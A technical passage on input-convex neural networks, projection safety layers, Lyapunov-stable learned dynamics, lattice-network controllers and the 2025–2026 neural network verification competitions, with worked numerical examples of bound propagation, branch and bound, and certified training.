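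Amos and colleagues trained such networks on simulated control tasks with Q-learning. This method moves $Q(s, a)$ towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so it needs the maximum over actions during training too. They compared the results with those of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a second network to propose actions, and normalised advantage functions (NAF), which make $Q$ a concave quadratic in the action so that a formula gives the best one. The table shows the highest test reward each method reached.

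| Task | DDPG | NAF | Partially input-convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 999 | 1,056 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,910 | 2,575 | 3,823 |
| Hopper | 1,501 | 1,100 | 831 |
| Humanoid | 524 | 5,001 | 433 |
| HumanoidStandup | 134,266 | 116,399 | 141,217 |
| Reacher | −6.10 | −6.31 | −5.08 |
| Swimmer | 49.8 | 69.7 | 64.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,604 | 1,007 | 298 |

The convex method was best on four of these tasks and worst on three, and all three methods did equally well on two further pendulum-balancing tasks. On Hopper and Walker2d, both concave methods did worse than DDPG, which may be because their $Q$ had to be concave. If swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle are equally good, a concave $Q$ must rate driving straight into it at least as highly. Concavity can't explain the result on Humanoid, though, because NAF's quadratic is also concave and scored more than ten times as much. The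 more likely cause was the training or the search for the best action, which Amos and colleagues did only approximately.

### Certified decisions from a learned cost

*Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* adds the missing certificate. At a candidate action, the method searches for a valid slope of the cost that the limits on the action can cancel. In the robot example, the cost is $-R$, and its valid slopes at (0.8, 0.2) are $(-2, -1) + \mu(1, 1)$ for any $\mu$ from 0 to 3. The speed limit can add $(\nu, 0)$ for any $\nu \ge 0$. With $\mu = \nu = 1$, the slope and the speed limit's contribution sum to zero, which proves the action is optimal.

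If no combination cancels, the cost falls in the direction opposite to the shortest possible sum. If the cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate $m$, it exceeds its minimum by at most $r^2/2m$, where $r$ is the length of that sum. The calculation must include the limits. At the known optima of the harder test problems, the network's slopes alone left an average residual of 1.12, which wrongly suggests that a better action exists. With the limits included, the residual was below $10^{-7}$ on every problem.

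The researchers also applied the method to a battery that buys and sells electricity in a Swedish price zone. They trained convex networks to predict the cost of a day's schedule, then minimised the predicted cost. On 90 such problems, the method found the optimum every time, in a median of 3.1 milliseconds. A general solver for the full convex program took 241 milliseconds. A standard optimiser that used ordinary gradients took 7 milliseconds but wrongly reported success on 5.6% of the problems.

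The resulting schedules were nevertheless poor. Average regret, the extra cost compared with the best schedule in hindsight, was 2.17 for the convex networks and 1.16 for leaving the battery unused. Putting ordinary forecasts into a hand-written cost formula gave a regret of only 0.005. The method certified 99.1% of its 1,089 decisions as optimal for the learned cost, so the fault lay in the learned cost itself, which exact optimisation could not correct.

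### Keeping actions within limits

A designer who doesn't trust the learned reward can let an unrestricted network propose an action and correct the proposal in a final layer. Suppose the network proposes $\hat a$ and a safety rule permits only actions with $g \cdot a \le h$. The permitted actions form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The nearest one to the proposal, called its projection, is

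$$a = \hat a - \frac{\max(0,\, g \cdot \hat a - h)}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

If $g = (1, 2)$, $h = 2$ and the proposal $\hat a$ is (1, 1), then $g \cdot \hat a = 3$, which is 1 over the limit. The layer subtracts $(1, 2)/5$ and outputs (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly on the boundary. No permitted action is closer to the proposal. A move of length $d$ changes $g \cdot a$ by at most $d\|g\|$, so removing the excess takes a move of length at least $1/\sqrt5$, about 0.45, which is the length of the layer's correction. If the proposal already satisfies the rule, the layer leaves it unchanged. The output therefore satisfies the rule for every input, without any verification of the network that made the proposal.

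With several rules, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, a convex problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) introduced a general network layer that solves quadratic programs. The solution satisfies a set of equations, and differentiating them shows how it changes when the proposal or the rules change. Developers can therefore train the network and the layer together. Solving the program for every action is slow if there are many variables or constraints, because the time grows with the cube of their number.

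Projection also removes the training gradient along $g$ while a single rule is active, because changing the proposal in that direction doesn't change the output. The network may therefore keep proposing forbidden actions, which the layer then corrects. The layer returns the permitted action nearest to the proposal, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that at most one rule is active at a time, so they can use the formula above instead of a solver. They also learn the rules' coefficients by training a network on past experience to predict how each safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall, will respond to the action. The prediction is linear in the action. In simulated tasks, they reported no violations with this layer, whereas penalising violations in the reward did not prevent them.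 But the layer enforces the predicted limit, so a prediction error can let an unsafe action through.

The assumption of one active rule can also fail. Suppose the robot in the projection example must also keep $a_1 \ge 0.9$. The proposal (1, 1) obeys this rule, but the corrected action (0.8, 0.6) breaks it. The nearest action that obeys both rules is (0.9, 0.55).

In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) give a formula that enforces several rules at once. Their layer changes only the quantities that break a rule. Here it holds $a_1$ at 1 and lowers $a_1 + 2a_2$ to 2, which gives (1, 0.5). This action obeys both rules but is 0.5 from the proposal, slightly farther than the nearest action that obeys both, which is 0.46 away. They prove that a network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules.

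The formula requires the rules to be linearly independent, so there can be no more rules than action coordinates. An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one rule. The robot's action has two coordinates, so limits on speed and turning rate leave no room for a rule about obstacles. *Πnet*, by Grontas and colleagues (2025), handles larger sets of convex constraints by computing the projection iteratively. Each action therefore takes many small steps to compute, and the result may violate the constraints slightly if the layer stops early.

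Independent rules never contradict each other, but with more rules than coordinates, there may be no permitted action. Suppose the limit on $a_1 + 2a_2$ drops from 2 to 0.8 while the robot must still keep $a_1 \ge 0.9$ and can't turn at a negative rate. No action satisfies all three rules, so the designer needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop or a backup controller. Another option is to let the solver break rules for a large penalty, which always produces an action but no longer guarantees that the action obeys the rules.

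The main objection to these layers is that they enforce only the constraints someone has written down. A speed limit does not stop a robot from parking in front of a fire exit. Even a well-chosen limit may fail if it applies only to the next step, because a car that obeys a rule about its next position at every moment can still reach a point where it is too late to brake. To rule this out, designers need a guarantee about the system's whole path.

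### Stability from a convex function

One such guarantee is stability, which means the system returns to a chosen resting point. Engineers usually prove it with a Lyapunov function $V$, which resembles energy in a system with friction. The function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path.

Manek and Kolter (2019), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train a model of a system's motion together with a Lyapunov function for it. They place the resting point at the origin and define

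$$V(x) = \sigma\big(g(x) - g(0)\big) + \varepsilon\|x\|^2,$$

where $g$ is an ICNN, $\sigma$ is a smooth version of the ReLU with $\sigma(0) = 0$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. $V$ is convex, and its minimum is at the origin. Convexity ensures that there is no other local minimum where the system could get stuck, and that the gradient $\nabla V$ is zero only at the origin.

An ordinary network $\hat f(x)$ proposes a velocity for each state, and the model corrects it:

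$$f(x) = \hat f(x) - \frac{\max\big(0,\, \nabla V(x) \cdot \hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}\,\nabla V(x).$$

This is the half-space projection again, with the rule $\nabla V \cdot f \le -\alpha V$. The left side is the rate at which $V$ changes along the path, so $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. Since $V(x) \ge \varepsilon\|x\|^2$, the state also approaches the origin exponentially fast.

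For example, let $V(x) = \|x\|^2$ and $\alpha = 1$. At the state (1, 0), $V$ is 1 and its gradient is (2, 0). Suppose the network proposes the velocity (0.5, 1), which would make $V$ rise at a rate of 1. The correction subtracts (1, 0), leaving (−0.5, 1), so $V$ falls at a rate of 1.

The guarantee holds only in continuous time. If a simulator takes a step of one time unit along the corrected velocity in the example, the state becomes (0.5, 1) and $V$ rises from 1 to 1.25. With this velocity, $V$ falls only if the step is shorter than 0.8.

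The method also assumes that the real system settles at a known point. A walking robot settles into a repeating gait instead, so a model with built-in stability would misrepresent it. Even if the assumption is correct, the theorem applies to the learned model, and the real system may behave differently.

The same idea can constrain a policy if the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that the velocity is $f_0(x) + G(x)a$ for known $f_0$ and $G$. The condition that $V$ must fall then limits the action to a half-space, which a projection layer can enforce. But in some states the action may have no immediate effect on $V$. If $V$ is not already falling fast enough there, no action satisfies the condition, and the policy again needs a fallback.

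Designers can also use an ordinary network for $V$ and check it after training. On a 2025 benchmark of 80 problems on Lyapunov-stable controllers, the verifier α,β-CROWN produced proofs for 68 and counterexamples for the other 12 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The verifier's developers report that a new technique more than halved the running time on Lyapunov problems. This approach doesn't require $V$ to be convex, but a controller may fail the check and need more training.

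### Controllers built from minimums and maximums

Some designers choose an architecture that makes checking the finished controller easier. A Two-Level Lattice network combines $N$ linear functions $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ in $M$ groups $s_1, \dots, s_M$:

$$f(x) = \max_{1 \le j \le M}\ \min_{i \in s_j}\ \ell_i(x).$$

The max-min form takes the smallest value in each group, then the largest of those. Like the min-max form that Anderson and colleagues studied, which takes the smallest of several maximums, it can represent every ReLU network but may need far more units.

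In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) proved that checking a lattice network takes polynomial time in the number of neurons if the number of inputs and the rest of the problem stay fixed. Two linear functions change order only at the hyperplane where they are equal. The network's $N$ linear functions give $N(N-1)/2$ hyperplanes, which cut the input space into regions. Within each region, the order of the functions is fixed, so the same one always determines the output. The network is therefore linear there, and a linear program can check each output constraint.

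In $n$ dimensions, $K$ hyperplanes create at most $\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{K}{k}$ regions, which is polynomial in $K$ for fixed $n$. With 64 linear functions and two inputs, there are 2,016 hyperplanes and at most about two million regions. With ten inputs, the limit is about $3 \times 10^{26}$. The result is consistent with the hardness proofs because they use one input for every variable of a logic formula, so $n$ grows with the formula. It also covers ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where each unit contributes one hyperplane.

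Checking can also be slow even when it takes polynomial time in the size of the lattice network, because that network may be enormous. A deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces relative to its number of units, and the equivalent lattice network must include every distinct linear function among those pieces.

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) speeds up checking that each output stays between a lower and an upper limit, which is a common specification. Each group is a concave function, so proving an upper limit takes about one linear program per group, which is fast even with many inputs.

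A lower limit is harder to prove. The output falls below $a$ only if every group does, and a group falls below $a$ if any of its members does. With two members in each of the $M$ groups, there are $2^M$ combinations. The tool instead examines the regions formed by the $N$ hyperplanes where $\ell_i(x) = a$. For 64 functions and two inputs, there are at most 2,081 regions, compared with two million for the general method. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

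Ferlez and colleagues compared the tool with three general verifiers on 240 random lattice networks with two inputs and 256 to 16,384 neurons. The tool settled all 240 problems in 17 seconds on four processor cores. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, nnenum settled 193, PeregriNN 186 and α,β-CROWN 153, and they took 960 to 1,800 times as long on average. The comparison favours the specialised tool because the general verifiers couldn't accept the natural layout of a lattice network, so the researchers had to convert each network to an equivalent one with many unnecessary connections.

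For a controller, these checks can extend to the system that it controls. Suppose a controller $f$ takes the system from state $x$ to $Ax + Bf(x)$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ are known. A set of states is forward invariant if the next state is in the set whenever the current one is, so a system that starts inside never leaves. A one-step safety layer lacks this long-run guarantee. Invariance is easy to check region by region, because the next state is a linear function of the current one within each region. Ferlez and Shoukry timed this check on random systems, but their randomly chosen sets were not invariant, so the tool could stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof of invariance would have to cover every region.

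A related check follows a set of starting states forward in time. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, divide the set into boxes small enough that the controller's output barely varies within each, then bound the next state for every box. They can calculate in advance how small the boxes may need to be, because the steepest of the $N$ linear functions bounds the controller's Lipschitz constant. That constant is hard to compute for a general ReLU network.

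L-TLLBox's developers compared it with NNV, a general tool for neural-network controllers, on 40 systems with two state variables. Each tool had up to four days per system to bound the state over three time steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40 and NNV finished 11. On those 11, L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times faster, and its final bounding boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. These systems are very small and have known linear dynamics, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a robot with dozens of joints.

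General verifiers have since improved on lattice networks. The 2025 competition included 32 problems with two-input lattice networks, again converted to the less efficient layout. Kaulen and colleagues report that five of the seven general tools solved all 32, proving 15 and finding counterexamples for 17. The specialised method may still be much faster, which matters when a designer must repeat a check thousands of times. But a designer no longer needs the special architecture to get an answer from a single check on a network of this size.

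## The case for unrestricted networks and better verifiers

General verifiers have caught up on small lattice networks, and defenders of unrestricted architectures expect this to happen more widely. The worst-case theorems may matter little for trained networks, where few undecided units and comfortable margins would keep the search short. If a trained network is hard to verify, its developers can train it differently or use better software, whereas choosing a convex network means giving up flexibility at the start.

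One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition is based on the hardness proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, it encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem. A network can therefore belong to a hard class and still be small enough to verify.

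### Bounds on a two-unit network

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The specification requires that the output never exceed 2.5. The true maximum is 2, reached for example at (1, 0), so the specification holds with a margin of 0.5.

Bound propagation computes outer limits on the values in a network, layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), is the range-tracking method that returned "unknown" on the danger-score network. In that network, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and IBP places the total between 0 and 4. The upper limit of 4 is too high to settle the question. The first unit reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so the total never reaches 4, but IBP doesn't track which input produced which value.

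A tighter method keeps each limit as a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the value $z$ that enters a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. On that range the ReLU's graph is a line with one bend, and the smallest convex set containing it is a triangle:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u}{u - l}(z - l).$$

Replacing the exact output with any $a$ in this triangle is the standard convex relaxation of a ReLU. (If $l$ and $u$ are on the same side of zero, the unit is linear and needs no relaxation.) In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so each unit's output is at most $z/2 + 1$. Adding the two limits gives

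$$f \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which intervals can't achieve. The new limit of 3 is better than 4 but still above 2.5.

CROWN, the algorithm at the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, carries linear limits like these back through all the layers to the input. For a lower limit it uses a single line, $a \ge \lambda z$. Any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 is valid, but the choice affects how tight the final limit is. In the example, $\lambda = 1/2$ for both units shows only that the output is at least $x_1$, and so at least −1, whereas $\lambda = 0$ gives the exact minimum of 0. A refinement, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient steps.

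### A relaxation is not a convex network

In "convex relaxation", the word "convex" describes the enlarged set of values that the verifier searches. The network doesn't change and need not be convex, so a verifier can relax any ReLU network, whatever the signs of its weights. But the search then includes values the network never produces. The limit of 3 above comes from letting both units output 1.5 on the input (1, 0), where both actually output 1.

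The two-unit example is an input-convex network, so its relaxed minimum, 0, is exact, but its relaxed maximum is too high. In a network with weights of both signs, either limit may be loose, and the looseness usually grows with depth.

### Relaxing several units together

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of verifiers can't improve on one linear program, which relaxes each ReLU separately to a triangle. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that program exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images. The resulting bounds were only slightly tighter than those from faster methods, so more computing within this family would not have helped much. A wide gap remained between the largest image changes the verifiers could prove harmless and the smallest changes that attacks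 needed to fool the network.

In the example, the barrier is 3. Getting below it without splitting into cases takes a constraint on both units at once. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the values that enter them. For any input in the box,

$$|z_1| + |z_2| = 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 2,$$

and a ReLU's output is never more than the absolute value of its input. The two outputs therefore add up to at most 2. Adding this inequality to the relaxation lowers the limit from 3 to 2, which is exact and proves the specification. Neither triangle implies it, because each triangle describes only one unit.

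Multi-neuron methods search for such joint constraints in larger networks. There are too many possible groups of units to consider them all, so these methods use only some of them. α,β-CROWN adds joint constraints as "cutting planes" and derives some of them from cases that its search has already ruled out.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether a unit is on or off. If the first unit of the example is off, it contributes nothing, and the output is at most $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1 \le 2$. That is below 2.5, so this case needs no more work.

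If the first unit is on, it contributes exactly $x_1 + x_2$, and the output is at most

$$x_1 + x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3.$$

This isn't enough, so the verifier splits again on the second unit. The output is $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ when that unit is off and $2x_1 \le 2$ when it is on. The output is now below 2.5 in every case, which completes the proof.

The search ended with three cases instead of four because it never had to split the first case. In a network with hundreds of undecided units, avoiding splits like this determines whether the search finishes. α,β-CROWN builds the on/off decisions into its bound calculation, so it can process thousands of cases at a time on a graphics processor (GPU) without solving a linear program for each. For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input range instead of splitting on whether units are on or off.

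### What verifiers solved in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmark sets with 3,373 problems, and 13 tools took part. The 2025 edition had 16 sets in its main track and ranked seven tools, according to Kaulen and colleagues. α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. It settled every problem in one set of tiny sentence classifiers, which made up nearly a third of the total, and 91% of the rest.

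The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 12 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
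| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |

Katz and colleagues verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, when some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. The controller problems matter for policies because each one covers the whole range of permitted states, rather than a small neighbourhood of one example. Half ended in a proof and half in a counterexample.

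A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, multiply computed values together, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, the tools solved problems only by finding counterexamples, never by proving that a specification held.

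Splitting into cases accounts for much of the winner's lead. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, looks for counterexamples with gradient steps and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's number, but only 544 proofs. It ran without a GPU, which probably reduced the number of proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, which suggests that good verifiers are starting to take much less work to build.

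The competition's new specification format can compare a network's outputs on two different inputs, which is necessary for checking a rule such as "more of a stated harm never raises the score". In the secondary track, four tools settled all 50 monotonicity checks on the collision-avoidance networks, finding a counterexample in every case. A better verifier can show that an unrestricted network violates such a rule, but the developers still have to find a network that satisfies it.

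Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times, nnenum 58 times and α,β-CROWN once. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. But the designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the remaining problems would be unlikely to reveal a false proof.

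A convex network's certificates are quick to check, whereas users of a general verifier usually have to trust a large program. Solving rates don't measure this advantage. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output checkable proofs.

Larger networks can also need more memory than a single GPU has. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques that developers use to train large models on many GPUs, although its experiments use only two GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides the calculation between GPUs, and it cut peak memory on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But it falls back on intervals for some units, which changed the final bounds by up to 792 on a network with six hidden layers.

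The other technique divides only the storage of the weights and reassembles one layer at a time. The limits stayed identical, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. But the technique saved no memory during branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes take up most of it. One network with 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB for its slopes.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

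Developers can train a network to be easier to verify without restricting its architecture. In certified training, they compute a lower bound on the margin over a box around each training example, and the loss penalises low values of that bound. This pushes the weights towards a network with positive margins and tight bounds. The weights can take either sign, and the architecture can still represent every function it could before.

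Training on interval limits alone can be too cautious, because the limits include values the network never reaches. MTL-IBP, a current method, adds the loss under an actual attack to the loss from the intervals, with a setting that controls the balance. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. A radius of 2/255 means every pixel value can change by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

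| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
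| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

So this approach also reduces accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, as in the experiment by Kuelbs and colleagues. The networks here score about ten percentage points lower at the small radius and more than 35 points lower at the large one, although differences in architecture may explain part of the gap.

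The results at 2/255 also show why better verifiers matter. The wide network's certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower than the standard network's, but its timeout rate is 7.8 points higher, and each timeout counts as a failure to certify. A faster verifier might therefore put the wide network ahead. Even networks trained for verification can need a long search. The competition included 60 problems from these six networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 38, and SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none.

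No single method is best for every purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tunes each method for both accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. Plain interval training is among the best methods when accuracy on unaltered images matters more. MTL-IBP and SABR are the best for stronger guarantees. SABR computes limits only for a smaller box inside the permitted one.

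Some evidence also counts against the unrestricted approach. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improves certified training by having a network learn from another that resists attacks but has no proof of robustness. The paper leaves CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 out of its comparison of recent gains because methods based on Lipschitz constants are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. Many of those methods build a limit on the network's steepness into its architecture, so a restricted design seems to give better guarantees at this radius than an unrestricted one with certified training.

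Certified training arguably restricts the network too, by steering it towards functions that simple bounds describe well. But developers can adjust its strength and apply it only to the specifications they need, whereas a sign condition on the weights applies everywhere.

### Short proofs that verifiers miss

A general verifier may use a lot of computation on a question that has a simple answer. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose robustness they could establish by other means, then tested five verifiers on them. One family of these networks, "input-corner", relies on convexity.

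In an input-corner network, the correct class always scores 0. Every other class scores $h_k(x) - \beta_k$, where $h_k$ is convex because it is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so the researchers evaluate $h_k$ at the corners and set $\beta_k$ slightly above the largest value. Every wrong class then scores below 0 everywhere in the box.

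The two-unit network from earlier is a small version of this. Its values at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its maximum is 2, and a wrong class that scores $f(x) - 2.5$ always loses by at least 0.5. Bound propagation needed two splits to reach the same conclusion. Both units switch at the centre of the box, which makes the triangles large. Troxell and colleagues can place thousands of units this way.

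The 22 input-corner networks had 100 inputs, 16 to 4,096 hidden units of this kind, and slopes that varied by a factor of ten billion. The full test had 225 networks of nine types, all labelled robust. Each tool had 600 seconds per problem on a 32-core server.

| Verifier | Input-corner proofs (of 22) | All proofs (of 225) | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
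| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 19 | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 12 | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 0 | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

On the input-corner networks, three tools each failed 3 times out of 22, and Marabou failed 10 times. The zero recorded for nnenum doesn't indicate difficulty, because nnenum couldn't process these networks. Troxell and colleagues don't break the failures down by difficulty setting, but they observed that the tools slowed down or timed out as the interval limits became looser. The networks' slopes barely varied across sampled points in each box, so the likely obstacle was loose limits rather than complicated behaviour.

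They did vary the difficulty step by step for another family, in which each unit raises its input to a power instead of applying a ReLU. α,β-CROWN proved all five test problems at every power up to 16, then four at 18, three at 20 and two at 22. It also proved fewer problems as the box moved closer to the decision boundary. With the power fixed at 10, it proved five at a gap of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. The robust labels in this family come from a numerical search for violations rather than a proof.

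Someone who knows that a network is convex should use that knowledge directly. Checking the signs of the weights takes one pass, and if the scores depend on only ten inputs, the box has 1,024 corners to evaluate. With 100 relevant inputs, it has about $10^{30}$, which is too many to evaluate. Verifiers could look for such structure before searching, but each shortcut helps only with the structure its programmers anticipated. Three of the tools solved most of the input-corner problems without such a shortcut, even though the researchers had designed the networks to be difficult.

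Knowing the right answer in advance also exposed errors in the verifiers. When the box extended to 99.9% of the exact distance at which the classification changes, several tools reported counterexamples that didn't exist, mostly because of rounding tolerances. A separate test on networks known to be unsafe revealed a more dangerous bug in one popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name. When a specification could fail in several ways, for example because any of several wrong classes might score highest, one of the tool's routines appeared to return only the result for the last possibility it checked. It could therefore declare a network safe even after an earlier check had found a possible violation. The developers have since fixed the bug.

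## Which questions convexity makes easy and which it leaves hard

The input-corner networks were known to be robust because a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. Evaluating every corner gives the exact maximum, but each extra input doubles the number of corners. A linear program can find the minimum directly. Whether an input-convex network is easy to verify therefore depends on whether the specification requires its maximum or its minimum.

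### Lowest and highest outputs

The file-scoring ICNN from earlier is $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 2\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$. On the box where $x_1$ lies between 0.75 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.25 and 0.5, a linear program finds the minimum, 0.75, at (0.75, 0.5). The maximum is 1.75, at (1, 0.25), which is the largest of the four corner values 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Checking the corners is enough because every point in the box is a weighted average of them. By convexity, the function's value at that point is at most the same weighted average of the corner values, which can't exceed the largest corner value.

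Both units are on throughout this box, so $f$ is linear there and a linear program would also have found the maximum. On the whole unit square, the units switch between on and off, and the relaxed maximum is 2.5, whereas checking the corners gives the true maximum of 2.

With many inputs, there is probably no efficient way to find the maximum. The earlier hardness proof for one hidden layer used a network that adds up $w\,|x_u - x_v|$ over the edges of a graph, with weights $w$ of both signs. If every weight is positive, the network is an ICNN, since each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. Over the box where every input is between 0 and 1, its minimum is zero, which it reaches whenever all the inputs are equal. Its maximum lies at a corner and equals the largest total weight of edges between the two groups, over all ways of splitting the nodes into two groups. Finding that total is the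 maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

Finding the maximum is still manageable if there are few inputs. Twenty inputs give about a million corners, however many units the network has. Complexity theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, because the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, apart from a factor that depends only on a chosen parameter, here the input dimension $d$.

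### Reward caps, cost limits and class margins

If the reward is defined as the negative of an ICNN, it is easy to prove that forbidden behaviour never scores above some amount, but hard to prove that every approved behaviour scores at least some amount, because that means minimising a concave function. Proving that every approved behaviour outscores every forbidden one requires both bounds.

A predicted cost that is convex in the action suits planning but not verification. A solver can find the lowest-cost action exactly, but proving that the cost stays within a limit for every action in a set requires maximising a convex function. Designers can often avoid that problem by enforcing the limit on each chosen action instead. The actions within the limit form a convex set, so a solver can restrict its choice to them. If $f$ is the cost and the limit is 1, some actions in the box above exceed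 the limit, but adding the constraint $3x_1 - x_2 \le 2$ is enough to exclude them.

A single ICNN score protects only the flagged class, and giving each class its own ICNN score makes the margins between classes harder to verify. Any network with one hidden layer is a difference of two ICNNs, one containing the units with positive output weights and the other containing the units with negative output weights. Proving a margin between two ICNN scores is therefore as hard as verifying unrestricted networks with one hidden layer.

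### Lipschitz constants and zonotopes

A Lipschitz constant can supply the certificate that the tangent plane can't. Suppose the detector flagged a file only if $f$ exceeded 1. The point (0.4, 0.45) scores 0, and the steepest slope of $f$ is $\sqrt{10}$, so every point within a Euclidean distance of $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.316, is also unflagged. The steepest slope is easy to find for two units, but for a large ICNN the difficulty depends on how one measures distance.

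The steepest slope has a geometric description. Each hidden unit corresponds to an arrow from the origin to the point given by its input weights times its output weight. For $f$, the arrows end at (1, 1) and (2, −2). They form two sides of a parallelogram whose corners are the four slopes that $f$ can have: (0, 0) with both units off, (1, 1) or (2, −2) with one on, and their sum, (3, −1), with both on. The Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the farthest corner, measured in the dual norm. With more units, the shape is a zonotope, the set of all points reached by adding together a fraction of each arrow, where each fraction can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, a third arrow in a new direction turns the parallelogram into a hexagon.

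The constants inside the units affect where they switch but not the zonotope, so remove them and call the resulting network $f_0$. If $Z$ is the zonotope, then

$$f_0(x) = \max_{y \in Z}\; y \cdot x.$$

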